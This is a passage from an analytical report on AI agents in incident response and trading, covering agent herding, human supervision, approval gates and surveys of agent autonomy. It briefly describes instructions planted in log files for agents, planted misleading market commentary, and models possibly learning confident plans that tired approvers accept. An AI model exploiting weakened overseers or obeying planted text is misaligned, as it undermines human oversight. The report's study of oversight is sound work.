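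The project will examine what makes agents' decisions more alike, whether stress amplifies the effect, and whether interventions can change it. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report, but has not published any findings on herding. A comparison with fixed rules won't show whether agents herd more than people do.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language-model agents to repeat an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had each received a private hint about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. A participant who ignores the hint to copy the crowd is herding. The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models let others' trades override their hints in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20%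 for the professionals. In those cases, the models traded against the crowd.

The models gave very few rational responses once the hints were relabelled so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, which suggests they weren't simply more logical. Models told to maximise profit sometimes did let earlier trades override their hints when that was profitable, and a trading firm would probably give its agents similar instructions.

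Agents can also trade alike without copying each other, if they read the same information in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then measured how similar the remainders were. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

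(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. With 100 independent agents, the variance would fall to about 0.0002. With the measured correlation, it stays just above 0.010, so adding agents removes only about half the variance.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and having the same developer made no clear difference. This supports Hall's expectation that trading systems will converge, and suggests that buying models from different companies may not prevent it. The evidence is thin because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

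The researchers then put models into a simulated market where an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But in markets made up entirely of models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when every model received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With this commentary, orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

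This test is extreme because the misleading commentary was unanimous, appeared in every round, and told the agents to trade on the lower value. The test therefore partly measures whether models obey a planted instruction. Still, the two studies are compatible. Hansen and Lee found little copying when each agent had its own hint, while Ross and colleagues found that agents made the same mistake when they were all given the same false story.

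*Ex Machina* simulates investors who must decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error withdrew too often when the fund might default, which made it more fragile. Language-model agents formed different beliefs from one another, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. The type of AI can therefore matter as much as the number of firms using it.

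*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading. The experiments also don't isolate speed. In the market built by Ross and colleagues, every agent acts once per round, so the results can't show whether the false story would have done less harm with slower agents.

### Rare failures, live pressure and long-run effects

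The largest groups in ANI-Gamut had only 20 runs, so even a group with no accidents couldn't rule out an accident rate of one in ten. Larger tests help only with the kinds of failure they include. Dai and colleagues' 1,664 faults cover 11 types, each with a single known cause. They don't show how the system would handle another type, or two faults at once. Zhao and colleagues recommend including incidents whose true cause isn't among the agent's options, and counting a request for help as a success.

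Test beds also remove much of what makes a live incident difficult. Dai and colleagues ran each action in a fresh copy of the service, so one bad repair couldn't complicate the next decision. Gao and colleagues used recorded attacks, so the intruder couldn't notice the defence and change tactics. A real intruder might also write instructions into a log file, hoping the agent will follow them, a risk that Zhao and colleagues include in their survey.

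Long-run effects are even harder to test. Over the 17 weeks at Amazon, the team's runbook grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000, partly because the agent suggested additions. D'Antonio and Xie hadn't tested what happens over months or years, when old instructions become wrong. They recommend not letting an agent read its own feedback, because it could then treat one mistaken suggestion as evidence for the next. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues found no study showing that an agent's experience made a later repeat of the same incident cheaper to resolve.

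Test results can also go out of date when the model, its tools or the service changes. Zhao and colleagues suggest returning an agent to "shadow mode" after such a change, where it investigates live incidents and records what it would do while people handle the response. This lets an operator estimate p and the agent's speed under real conditions without risking an outage. The operator can't measure D this way, because nobody carries out the agent's mistaken actions.

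## Experiments on people who supervise fast automation

The approval-gate rule depends on the catch rate (v), the share of an agent's errors that a person would stop. Running the agent in shadow mode can show how often it is wrong, but it can't measure v, and the shop example assumed a value of 50%. Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Their experiments rarely measure a catch rate directly, but they show what tends to lower it.

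### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes most of the unusual cases. When the automatic control fails, something is usually wrong with the process too, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal. But operators mostly watch while the automation runs, so their skills fade from lack of practice.

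The operator may also not know the system's current state. Someone running a plant by hand remembers what it has been doing and can anticipate what it will do next. This knowledge takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. The shop's engineer had 12 minutes between the page and the approval, and spent some of those waking up and logging in. The agent's explanation helps the engineer catch up, but the engineer is judging the agent's proposal using the agent's own account of the problem.

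Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Requiring a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that anyone who must follow the details needs a computer that works at a human pace, even if that is less efficient. Slowing an agent to that pace would give up much of the speed the organisation bought it for. But for failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was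 necessary. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this argument. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, at levels of control ranging from manual to fully automated, and then the system failed. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

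Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten levels of automation in an experiment with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate as many as possible before the boxes reached it. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation switched off three times and left the student in manual control for a minute.

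The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer worked out the options together. In the level of automation closest to an approval gate, the computer generated the options, the person chose one and the computer carried it out. Students performed about as well at that level as when the computer also made the choice, with no significant difference between the two. This is discouraging for approval gates, although a comparison of ten levels with only 30 students could easily miss a modest benefit.

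*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a later paper apparently on the same experiment, reports that automating the execution helped only while the automation worked. Students recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been handling the execution for them. An engineer who still performs some rollbacks by hand may therefore be better prepared for a failed rollback than one who only approves them.

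Research on driving gives a rough idea of how long people need to take over from automation. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely, even though they are already in the driver's seat. A 40-second delay would hardly matter in a 20-minute outage, but a faulty trading program can place a great many orders in 40 seconds.

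### When the advice is wrong

An approver only has to spot bad proposals, not take over. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs discussed its effect during incidents in a Q&A that Salter (2026) published as *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*. She said that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it, and credited a talk by J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at Chime. Reed cites an experiment with nurses in another talk on the subject, *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, and that experiment is very probably the evidence behind Long's remark.

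Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran that experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Some cases came with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, some with AI notes highlighting relevant data, some with both, and some with neither. Participants did well if they were more worried about the patients who actually needed emergency care.

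*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The percentages describe how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average concern rating three points higher than other patients. A 67% improvement widens that gap to five points, a 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline means the nurse worries slightly more about the patients who are safe.

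The worst predictions therefore hurt performance nearly twice as much as the best ones improved it. The AI could still be worth using, because participants would do about 53% better on average if 4% of its predictions were as bad as the worst ones and the rest were as good as the best. But v depends only on how people perform on the misleading cases, where these participants could hardly tell the groups apart or got them the wrong way round.

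Explanations didn't solve the problem. Participants followed the prediction even when the notes highlighted data that didn't support it. Notes without a prediction had similar but smaller benefits and harms. Reed concludes that AI is more useful in an incident for gathering evidence than for recommending an action. In the shop, the agent could show the engineer the rising memory use and the time of the release without recommending a rollback. The engineer would then need longer to decide, so h would rise along with v.

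The experiment varied the AI's help but not the time available, and participants didn't have to approve any actions. Most were students, and on-call engineers can run their own checks before they answer. Still, the researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Senior engineers may therefore fail to recover from them too.

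A more reliable agent may also make the people who approve its actions less careful. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a visibly flawed AI spent more time on each application and checked its output, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more to it.

Suppose the shop's improved agent makes mistakes in 4% of its actions instead of 8%, but its approver relaxes and catches 25% of them instead of 50%. Mistakes that get through fall only from 4% of actions to 3%, while those the approver stops fall from 4% to 1%. With $2 million at stake, the value of the gate drops from $80,000 per action to $20,000, which is less than the $60,000 the delay costs.

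### Hurried and repeated approvals

Systematic reviews in healthcare have found that people rely too heavily on software when the task is complex, they have a lot to think about, or checking takes effort, according to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. All three conditions apply during a serious outage. Long adds that reading an AI's "wall of text" in an incident takes more effort than judging a colleague's brief remark, because responders know from experience which colleagues to trust.

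A recommendation can also slow people down. A U.S. Air Force summary of about four decades of research lists longer decision times, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy, among the problems with decision aids. Bainbridge described one experiment in which computer help made results worse because operators still made the decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

An organisation under pressure may still require engineers to approve proposals but urge them to do it faster. The table uses invented catch rates to show how that could affect the shop, where each minute costs $5,000 and 4% of proposals are wrong. It assumes the engineer needs five minutes to wake up and log in before starting a review.

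| Review time | Total wait | Catch rate | Net value of gate if D = $2 million | Net value of gate if D = $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 20% | −$19,000 | $125,000 |
| 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 50% | −$20,000 | $340,000 |
| 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 60% | −$77,000 | $355,000 |

With $20 million at stake, cutting the review from seven minutes to two saves $25,000 in delay but lets through another $240,000 of expected damage. With $2 million at stake, a review of any length loses money. A quick review is therefore a poor compromise in both cases, at least if catch rates depend on review time roughly as assumed here. None of the experiments above measured how catch rates vary with review time for agents.

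Repetition, like hurry, can weaken supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians by Ancker and colleagues (2017), which found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder from medical software fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways. Overloaded clinicians tended to ignore the software, but an overloaded approver would probably agree with it, because clicking "approve" is the easiest way to clear the request.

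In a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They argue that an agent produces more than a person can read, so the person falls back on shortcuts. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests. The less they work on the problem themselves, the less able they are to spot the next mistake.

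Approvals may also create a feedback loop. If developers count them as successes when training the next model, that model could learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this possibility but don't claim to have observed the whole loop.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise one step of a plan already under way. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. Some of their evidence of decline comes from self-reports and early studies of other activities, such as essay writing, so we can't use it to estimate how much v would fall among working engineers.

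Several agents can overload an attentive reviewer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it considers. This too is analysis rather than an experiment, but arithmetic shows how saturation could happen. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per request can handle 120 an hour, so 20 agents that each send a request every ten minutes would take up all of the reviewer's time. With 40 agents, the reviewer would have to leave half the requests unanswered or spend only 15 seconds on each.

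Hiring a second reviewer would help if the requests were independent. If one agent wants to take a server out of service while another sends extra traffic to it, each reviewer might approve a change that is safe alone but harmful when combined with the other change.

### Losing the skill to judge

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

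The rate fell by about a fifth within months. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain part of the fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or very large.

It's unclear how far this applies to engineers. The doctors looked for visual patterns many times a week, while an on-call engineer investigates faults that are rarer and more varied. Engineers may lose less skill because they use the same knowledge in their daily work, but they also get less practice with incidents to begin with. Suppose five engineers share ten serious incidents a year, so each leads two. If an agent resolves nine of the ten by itself, each engineer leads one every five years.

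The most important task for traders who supervise fast programs is to recognise when a market or a program is behaving abnormally and decide whether to stop. A supervisor who has seen only calm markets has no practice at this. Traders don't need to practise placing orders in microseconds, so the research on long periods of watching seems more relevant to them than the colonoscopy study.

Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the skills of the first people to supervise an automated plant, who had usually run it by hand. The same could happen on a trading desk or an on-call team, so a catch rate measured among today's engineers may overstate the rate for people who join after the agents arrive.

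Laboratory results call for some caution. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critique of the evidence behind predictions about levels of automation. They want researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. An experiment in which thirty students eliminate boxes can show that a mechanism exists, but the results may not apply to a team of engineers who can talk to each other, disagree and call for help.

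### Watching, practising and failing without automation

Asking people to do more doesn't necessarily make them notice more, so these findings don't mean that people should approve every step. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that researchers had assumed a medium degree of automation would provide the benefits of automation while keeping the operator alert, but the few systematic studies gave mixed results. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students missed the most boxes under fully manual control.

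Watching and intervening could work better than approving each action if an alarm directs the person to the few actions that look unusual. Someone who examines three unusual actions properly may stop more mistakes than someone who clicks through 100 approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, despite their paper's title. They suggest letting agents do some things without approval, having software check what doesn't need judgement, and presenting related changes together. Watching and intervening depends on the alarm detecting the dangerous action and on the person having time to stop it.

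Long prefers a stricter arrangement, in which AI can read data during an incident but can't change anything. She argues that any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that incidents are confusing enough without engineers having to undo a bizarre decision an AI carried out at speed. Read-only access would avoid approval fatigue, but every repair would have to wait for an engineer.

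Practice might preserve the skills that automation erodes. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that was impractical, simulator training. Experts in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggest periodically taking the AI away. An engineering team could do this during minor daytime incidents, when a delay does little harm.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, recommends incident simulators like those airlines use. Airline captains in the United States must return for training or a check every six months. Kalache works for Rootly, an incident-response company that helped develop an incident simulator, and he doesn't cite a test showing that simulator exercises keep engineers' skills from fading.

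He also predicts that agents will reduce the average time to recovery while complex incidents take longer. Suppose 95% of a company's incidents take 20 minutes and the rest take two hours, for an average of 25 minutes. If agents cut the routine incidents to eight minutes but unpractised engineers need four hours for the complex ones, the average falls to just under 20 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would see an improvement and might cancel the drills.

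Practice doesn't make people reliable under pressure, however. Kalache recalls TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost thrust from one propeller shortly after take-off. The aircraft could have kept flying on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. An engineer who diagnoses an outage without an agent can also pick the wrong cause, so removing the agent to avoid its mistakes would bring back some human ones. In the nurse experiment, neither the participants nor the AI did better in every case.

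### The approval gate with a less effective approver

The shop's best policy was to require approval for switching to a backup and for deleting data, but not for restarts or rollbacks. That assumed a catch rate of 50%. The table below shows the recalculated result for the same 100 actions, which include eight switches and two deletions. Each approval still costs $60,000 in delay.

| Catch rate | Gate saves per switch | Gate saves per deletion | Net gain from gating both | Net gain from gating deletions only |
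|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $680,000 |
| 25% | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $80,000 | −$280,000 | $40,000 |

The gate on switches pays for itself only if the approver catches more than 30% of mistakes, while the threshold for the gate on deletions is 7.5%. A shop that gates both and finds that its approver catches 25% should remove the gate on switches. It could also try to improve the approver, since raising the catch rate from 25% back to 50% would prevent another $800,000 of damage over these 100 actions, enough to fund a lot of training.

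To choose, the shop needs to know its own catch rate, which it can measure much faster than the agent's rate of serious mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and recording whether people notice them. The shop could send its engineers 40 wrong proposals that the system won't carry out even if approved. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and Bainbridge warned that artificially frequent failures would destroy the operator's trust in the system. Dell'Acqua's results with recruiters suggest that some distrust keeps people alert, so the engineers may also do better during the test than usual. If they catch ten of the 40, the true rate is probably between 14% and 40%. That range is enough to justify keeping the gate on deletions, but not to decide whether switches should have one.

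## How much authority organisations give to agents

In 2026, organisations in almost every kind of business used agents to investigate problems, but they seldom let agents take an important action alone, even where waiting was costly. This only partly fits the idea that such decisions depend mainly on how much delay costs. If they did, firms would first drop approval where each minute of delay loses a lot of money and mistakes are easy to undo, as with a rollback during an outage, and keep it where an answer can wait until morning. Organisations also have to decide what an agent may do long before they have good figures for how often it makes mistakes or how often their approvers catch them.

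### A million tool calls

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's developer interface. A tool call is one step in which a model uses software, for example to run a command or send a message. A Claude model read each call in context and judged whether a person was involved, what safeguards existed and whether anyone could undo the action.

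Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way, 80% as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% as irreversible. Having a human in the loop does not necessarily mean that a person had to approve the action. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude's classifications were nearly always right when they indicated that nobody was involved, but they sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat the estimates of involvement as an upper bound. However, a customer may have somebody review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

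The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. It is only partly reassuring, because it measures how often agents take irreversible actions, not how much damage those actions do. An agent that reads 124 files and then deletes the only copy of a database has also taken irreversible action in 0.8% of its calls. Applying the approval-gate rule would require knowing how many of those 8,000 actions a person approved, which the headline figures don't show.

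People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and Anthropic suspects that complex tasks also come from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. This fits the rule, which would give agents more autonomy where a mistake does less harm. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic can't tell whether any of the trades were real.

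The study also followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This report calls that moving from in the loop to on the loop.

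The interruptions may reflect good oversight, but they are weak evidence of it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many mistakes went by without an interruption. Watching also gets harder as turns get longer. Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display for only about half an hour. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

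These users were mostly writing software, where waiting a few minutes rarely loses a sale. They switched to automatic approval anyway, presumably because clicking "approve" was tedious, so its increased use doesn't show that delay is expensive.

These findings describe one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering. Because the sample counts calls, a long coding job weighs far more than a short task in another field. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

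Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions. For example, an engineer who tells an agent to "restore the previous release" decides what to do but leaves the agent most of the decisions about how to do it, including which commands to run on which machines.

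The June analysis excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. An agent that responds to alerts overnight would normally run that way, so the analysis largely omits the deployments that matter most to the speed argument.

### Agents investigate and engineers decide

One such agent works for the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because one model's answers were stalling midway. Within 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. It narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. The engineer on call read the diagnosis, chose between two courses of action and typed a one-sentence instruction.

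The approval gate probably added little delay here, because the diagnosis took much longer than the shop's three minutes. An engineer paged at 2:33 could have reached a computer before the agent finished, leaving only the time needed to read the diagnosis and choose.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and suggests that people can control the rest with approval gates. The percentage alone is little evidence of how much authority the agent has, since an agent whose calls are 99% read-only could still delete a server with one of the others. The agent's read-only access to the team's cloud accounts is better evidence, and makes it roughly an L2 investigator, like several of the systems that Zhao and colleagues audited.

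The team has also set up the agent to consult models from three companies in ambiguous cases and gather more evidence if they disagree. Engineers have stored hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs. That would suggest a low error rate if they had corrected every mistake, but Somarouthu doesn't claim that they did. The account comes from a developer at the company that sells the tool, and it describes a night when the tool worked.

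Palcuie, an engineer at Anthropic, gives a less flattering account of similar work in the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, which describes keeping Claude running with Claude's help. The team has not handed over its on-call shifts to Claude and is still hiring engineers. If any team could hand them over, it should be this one, because Palcuie's colleagues build the model and put no limit on its use.

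Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, it traced a burst of errors to requests containing exactly 22 images. It then checked who was sending them and found about 200 accounts from a batch of roughly 4,000 created at about the same time. Without Claude, Palcuie would have logged an ordinary bug and never called the fraud team.

Claude does much worse at telling causes from coincidences. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results for each conversation so they don't have to process the earlier text again. When they lose those results, they redo the work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and the service needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions fixed this case, but Palcuie expects the same confusion in other cases.

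An agent with standing permission to add servers would have spent money on them and left the real fault in place. An approval gate would have helped only if the approver doubted the agent's explanation, and Palcuie thinks a new colleague would have accepted it. The agent got this recurring incident wrong almost every time, however good its average was. At Kiro, the agent left two explanations open, one of which was also a capacity problem, so it matters that an engineer made the final choice.

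Palcuie does not object to a quick rollback where rollbacks are easy, since engineers can see within minutes whether the errors fall. This is consistent with the approval-gate rule, because the action takes little effort and can be reversed. Google's AI Operator already works without approval on minor incidents.

Much of the time saved so far hasn't required operators to accept unapproved changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that showing engineers a likely cause cut Google's average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in a controlled comparison. Dashboards that gather the evidence automatically cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support, though the paper gives less detail on how Google measured that. A 44% cut would take about 13 minutes off a 30-minute response, slightly more than the shop would save by removing its 12-minute approval gate.

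*AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on a product that the start-up NeuBird AI launched in December. Its agent acts as incident commander, coordinating the response and calling in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said a large technology company used to take a week to roll out a security patch, and that the agent could do it in "milliseconds to seconds" under customers' own approvals and gates.

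Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so a claim of that speed means that the customer gave permission in advance, that software approves the patch, or that the figure leaves out the wait for approval. With advance permission, the agent has bounded authority. If the figure leaves out the wait, the agent only carries out an approved change quickly. A buyer would need to know which applies, because only advance permission removes the human delay. The claim comes from an interview at an Amazon conference, where SiliconANGLE's video studio was a paid media partner.

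### Trading firms automated long ago, without agents

Trading rewards speed the most, and long before language models existed, trading firms let conventional programs place orders in their fastest markets without a person approving each one. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reports that many firms make most of their trading decisions through automated processes, and that AI most often supplies one input to them. For instance, a firm buying a large block of shares over a day might use AI to forecast prices and volumes, and a conventional program to split the order and send the pieces.

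The board's members do not use fully autonomous AI for trading, and the review reports no known direct use of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents, for trading. Traders supervise the system and can step in, but they don't approve each trade. Separate controls that don't rely on AI block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. People have therefore moved from approving trades to setting limits, as the speed argument suggests they would, but the software that gained the authority to trade without approval is predictable and specialised.

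The review, which sees no clear need for separate AI rules, draws on discussions with members, who have an interest in reassuring regulators. Still, other evidence is consistent with its findings. The latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, found that 86% of firms used AI (reported in Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026). The figure was 75% in the previous edition (Bank of England, 2024) and 58% in 2022.

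Organisations have expanded their use of agents much more than the authority they give them. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays a *Financial Times* report on the same survey. About 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI from making trading decisions on its own.

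About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so 2% means roughly two firms. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could range from well under 1% to about 7%. The firms also described themselves, and some may call "high autonomy" what others consider routine automation. The 2024 edition can't be used to show a trend because it asked about individual uses of AI. It found that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

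The survey also suggests that, regardless of speed, firms have reason to be cautious about AI from outside suppliers. These suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A firm in that position can hardly estimate how often the agent will be wrong, so it has good reason to have a person check the agent's decisions before they take effect.

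In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a Risk.net report from November, traders give the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships as their reasons. Because they are predicting the future of their own jobs, their views are weak evidence of what agents could do, but decent evidence of what people on trading desks will currently accept. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), published a week later, also reports limited autonomy, although nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production.

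TabbFORUM's *State of AI in the Capital Markets 2026* (2026), which the data-software company InterSystems promotes on its website, however, reports that agentic systems already trigger pre-approved trades in live markets. The standards board's review came out in February, so practice may have changed since then. The two accounts may also be compatible, because an agent has very little to decide when a person has already fixed the terms of the trade.

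Cryptocurrency traders seem more willing to hand over control. Bots already trade on the exchanges, and in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), the head of the analytics company Nansen predicts that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Nansen's business depends on crypto traders, so this forecast deserves some scepticism. But these markets never close, and someone trading alone can't watch them around the clock, so an agent is useful even if it is no faster than a person.

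### Pressure to adopt quickly

Surveys about "speed" often measure how fast managers want to introduce agents rather than how fast the business needs to respond to events. One example is a survey for the tax-software company Avalara. It covered more than 1,500 chief financial officers and other senior finance leaders in the United States, Britain, India and Australia, all with recent experience of agents. Journal of Accountancy's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* paraphrases the main question as whether they felt pressure to quickly demonstrate a return on agents in the finance function. Half reported significant pressure and another 42% reported moderate pressure.

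That question combines pressure to show a return with urgency, though a leader could feel the first without the second. Neither part measures whether the company loses money when an invoice or a forecast waits an hour for approval. On priorities, 29% said they focused entirely on speed and 41% mostly on speed, while 7% put governance first. Speed here means how quickly the company rolls out agents, so a manager could rush to install an agent that then waits two days for someone to approve each of its suggestions.

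In all seven processes in the survey, the most common arrangement was for AI to recommend and a person to approve. The share of leaders who let AI act by itself and brought people in only for exceptions was highest in financial planning and analysis, at 19%, and below 15% in the other six processes. Companies under strong pressure to adopt agents therefore seem to have usually kept human approval, but their knowledge of the agents suffered. Among leaders, 36% had nobody specifically responsible for understanding how the agents work, and 23% said accountability for a serious error would be unclear or would rest with no single person or team.

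Avalara sells software for automating tax work, and its chief executive used the results to recommend agents with "clear controls". The survey was also limited to leaders with experience of agents, so it left out companies that had decided against them.

In a much smaller survey, theCUBE Research asked 25 technology and security leaders directly about safeguards, for a conference run by its own media company (Faye, 2026, *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*). Nineteen had agents in production, and none of the 19 let the agents carry out high-risk actions without human involvement. With so few respondents, up to about 15% of similar companies could still allow it. Each company presumably decided for itself which actions counted as high-risk.

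Only four of the 25 companies had rehearsed an incident involving AI or an agent, and 11 acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems. These companies rely on the approver to prevent mistakes and have done little to prepare for the ones that get through. In the approval-gate rule, they have worked on v and neglected D. Restoring the agent doesn't reverse the changes it has already made to records and payments, so a company that can't trace the agent's actions may face a long repair after a single bad approval.

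The surveys differ enough that their percentages shouldn't go into one average:

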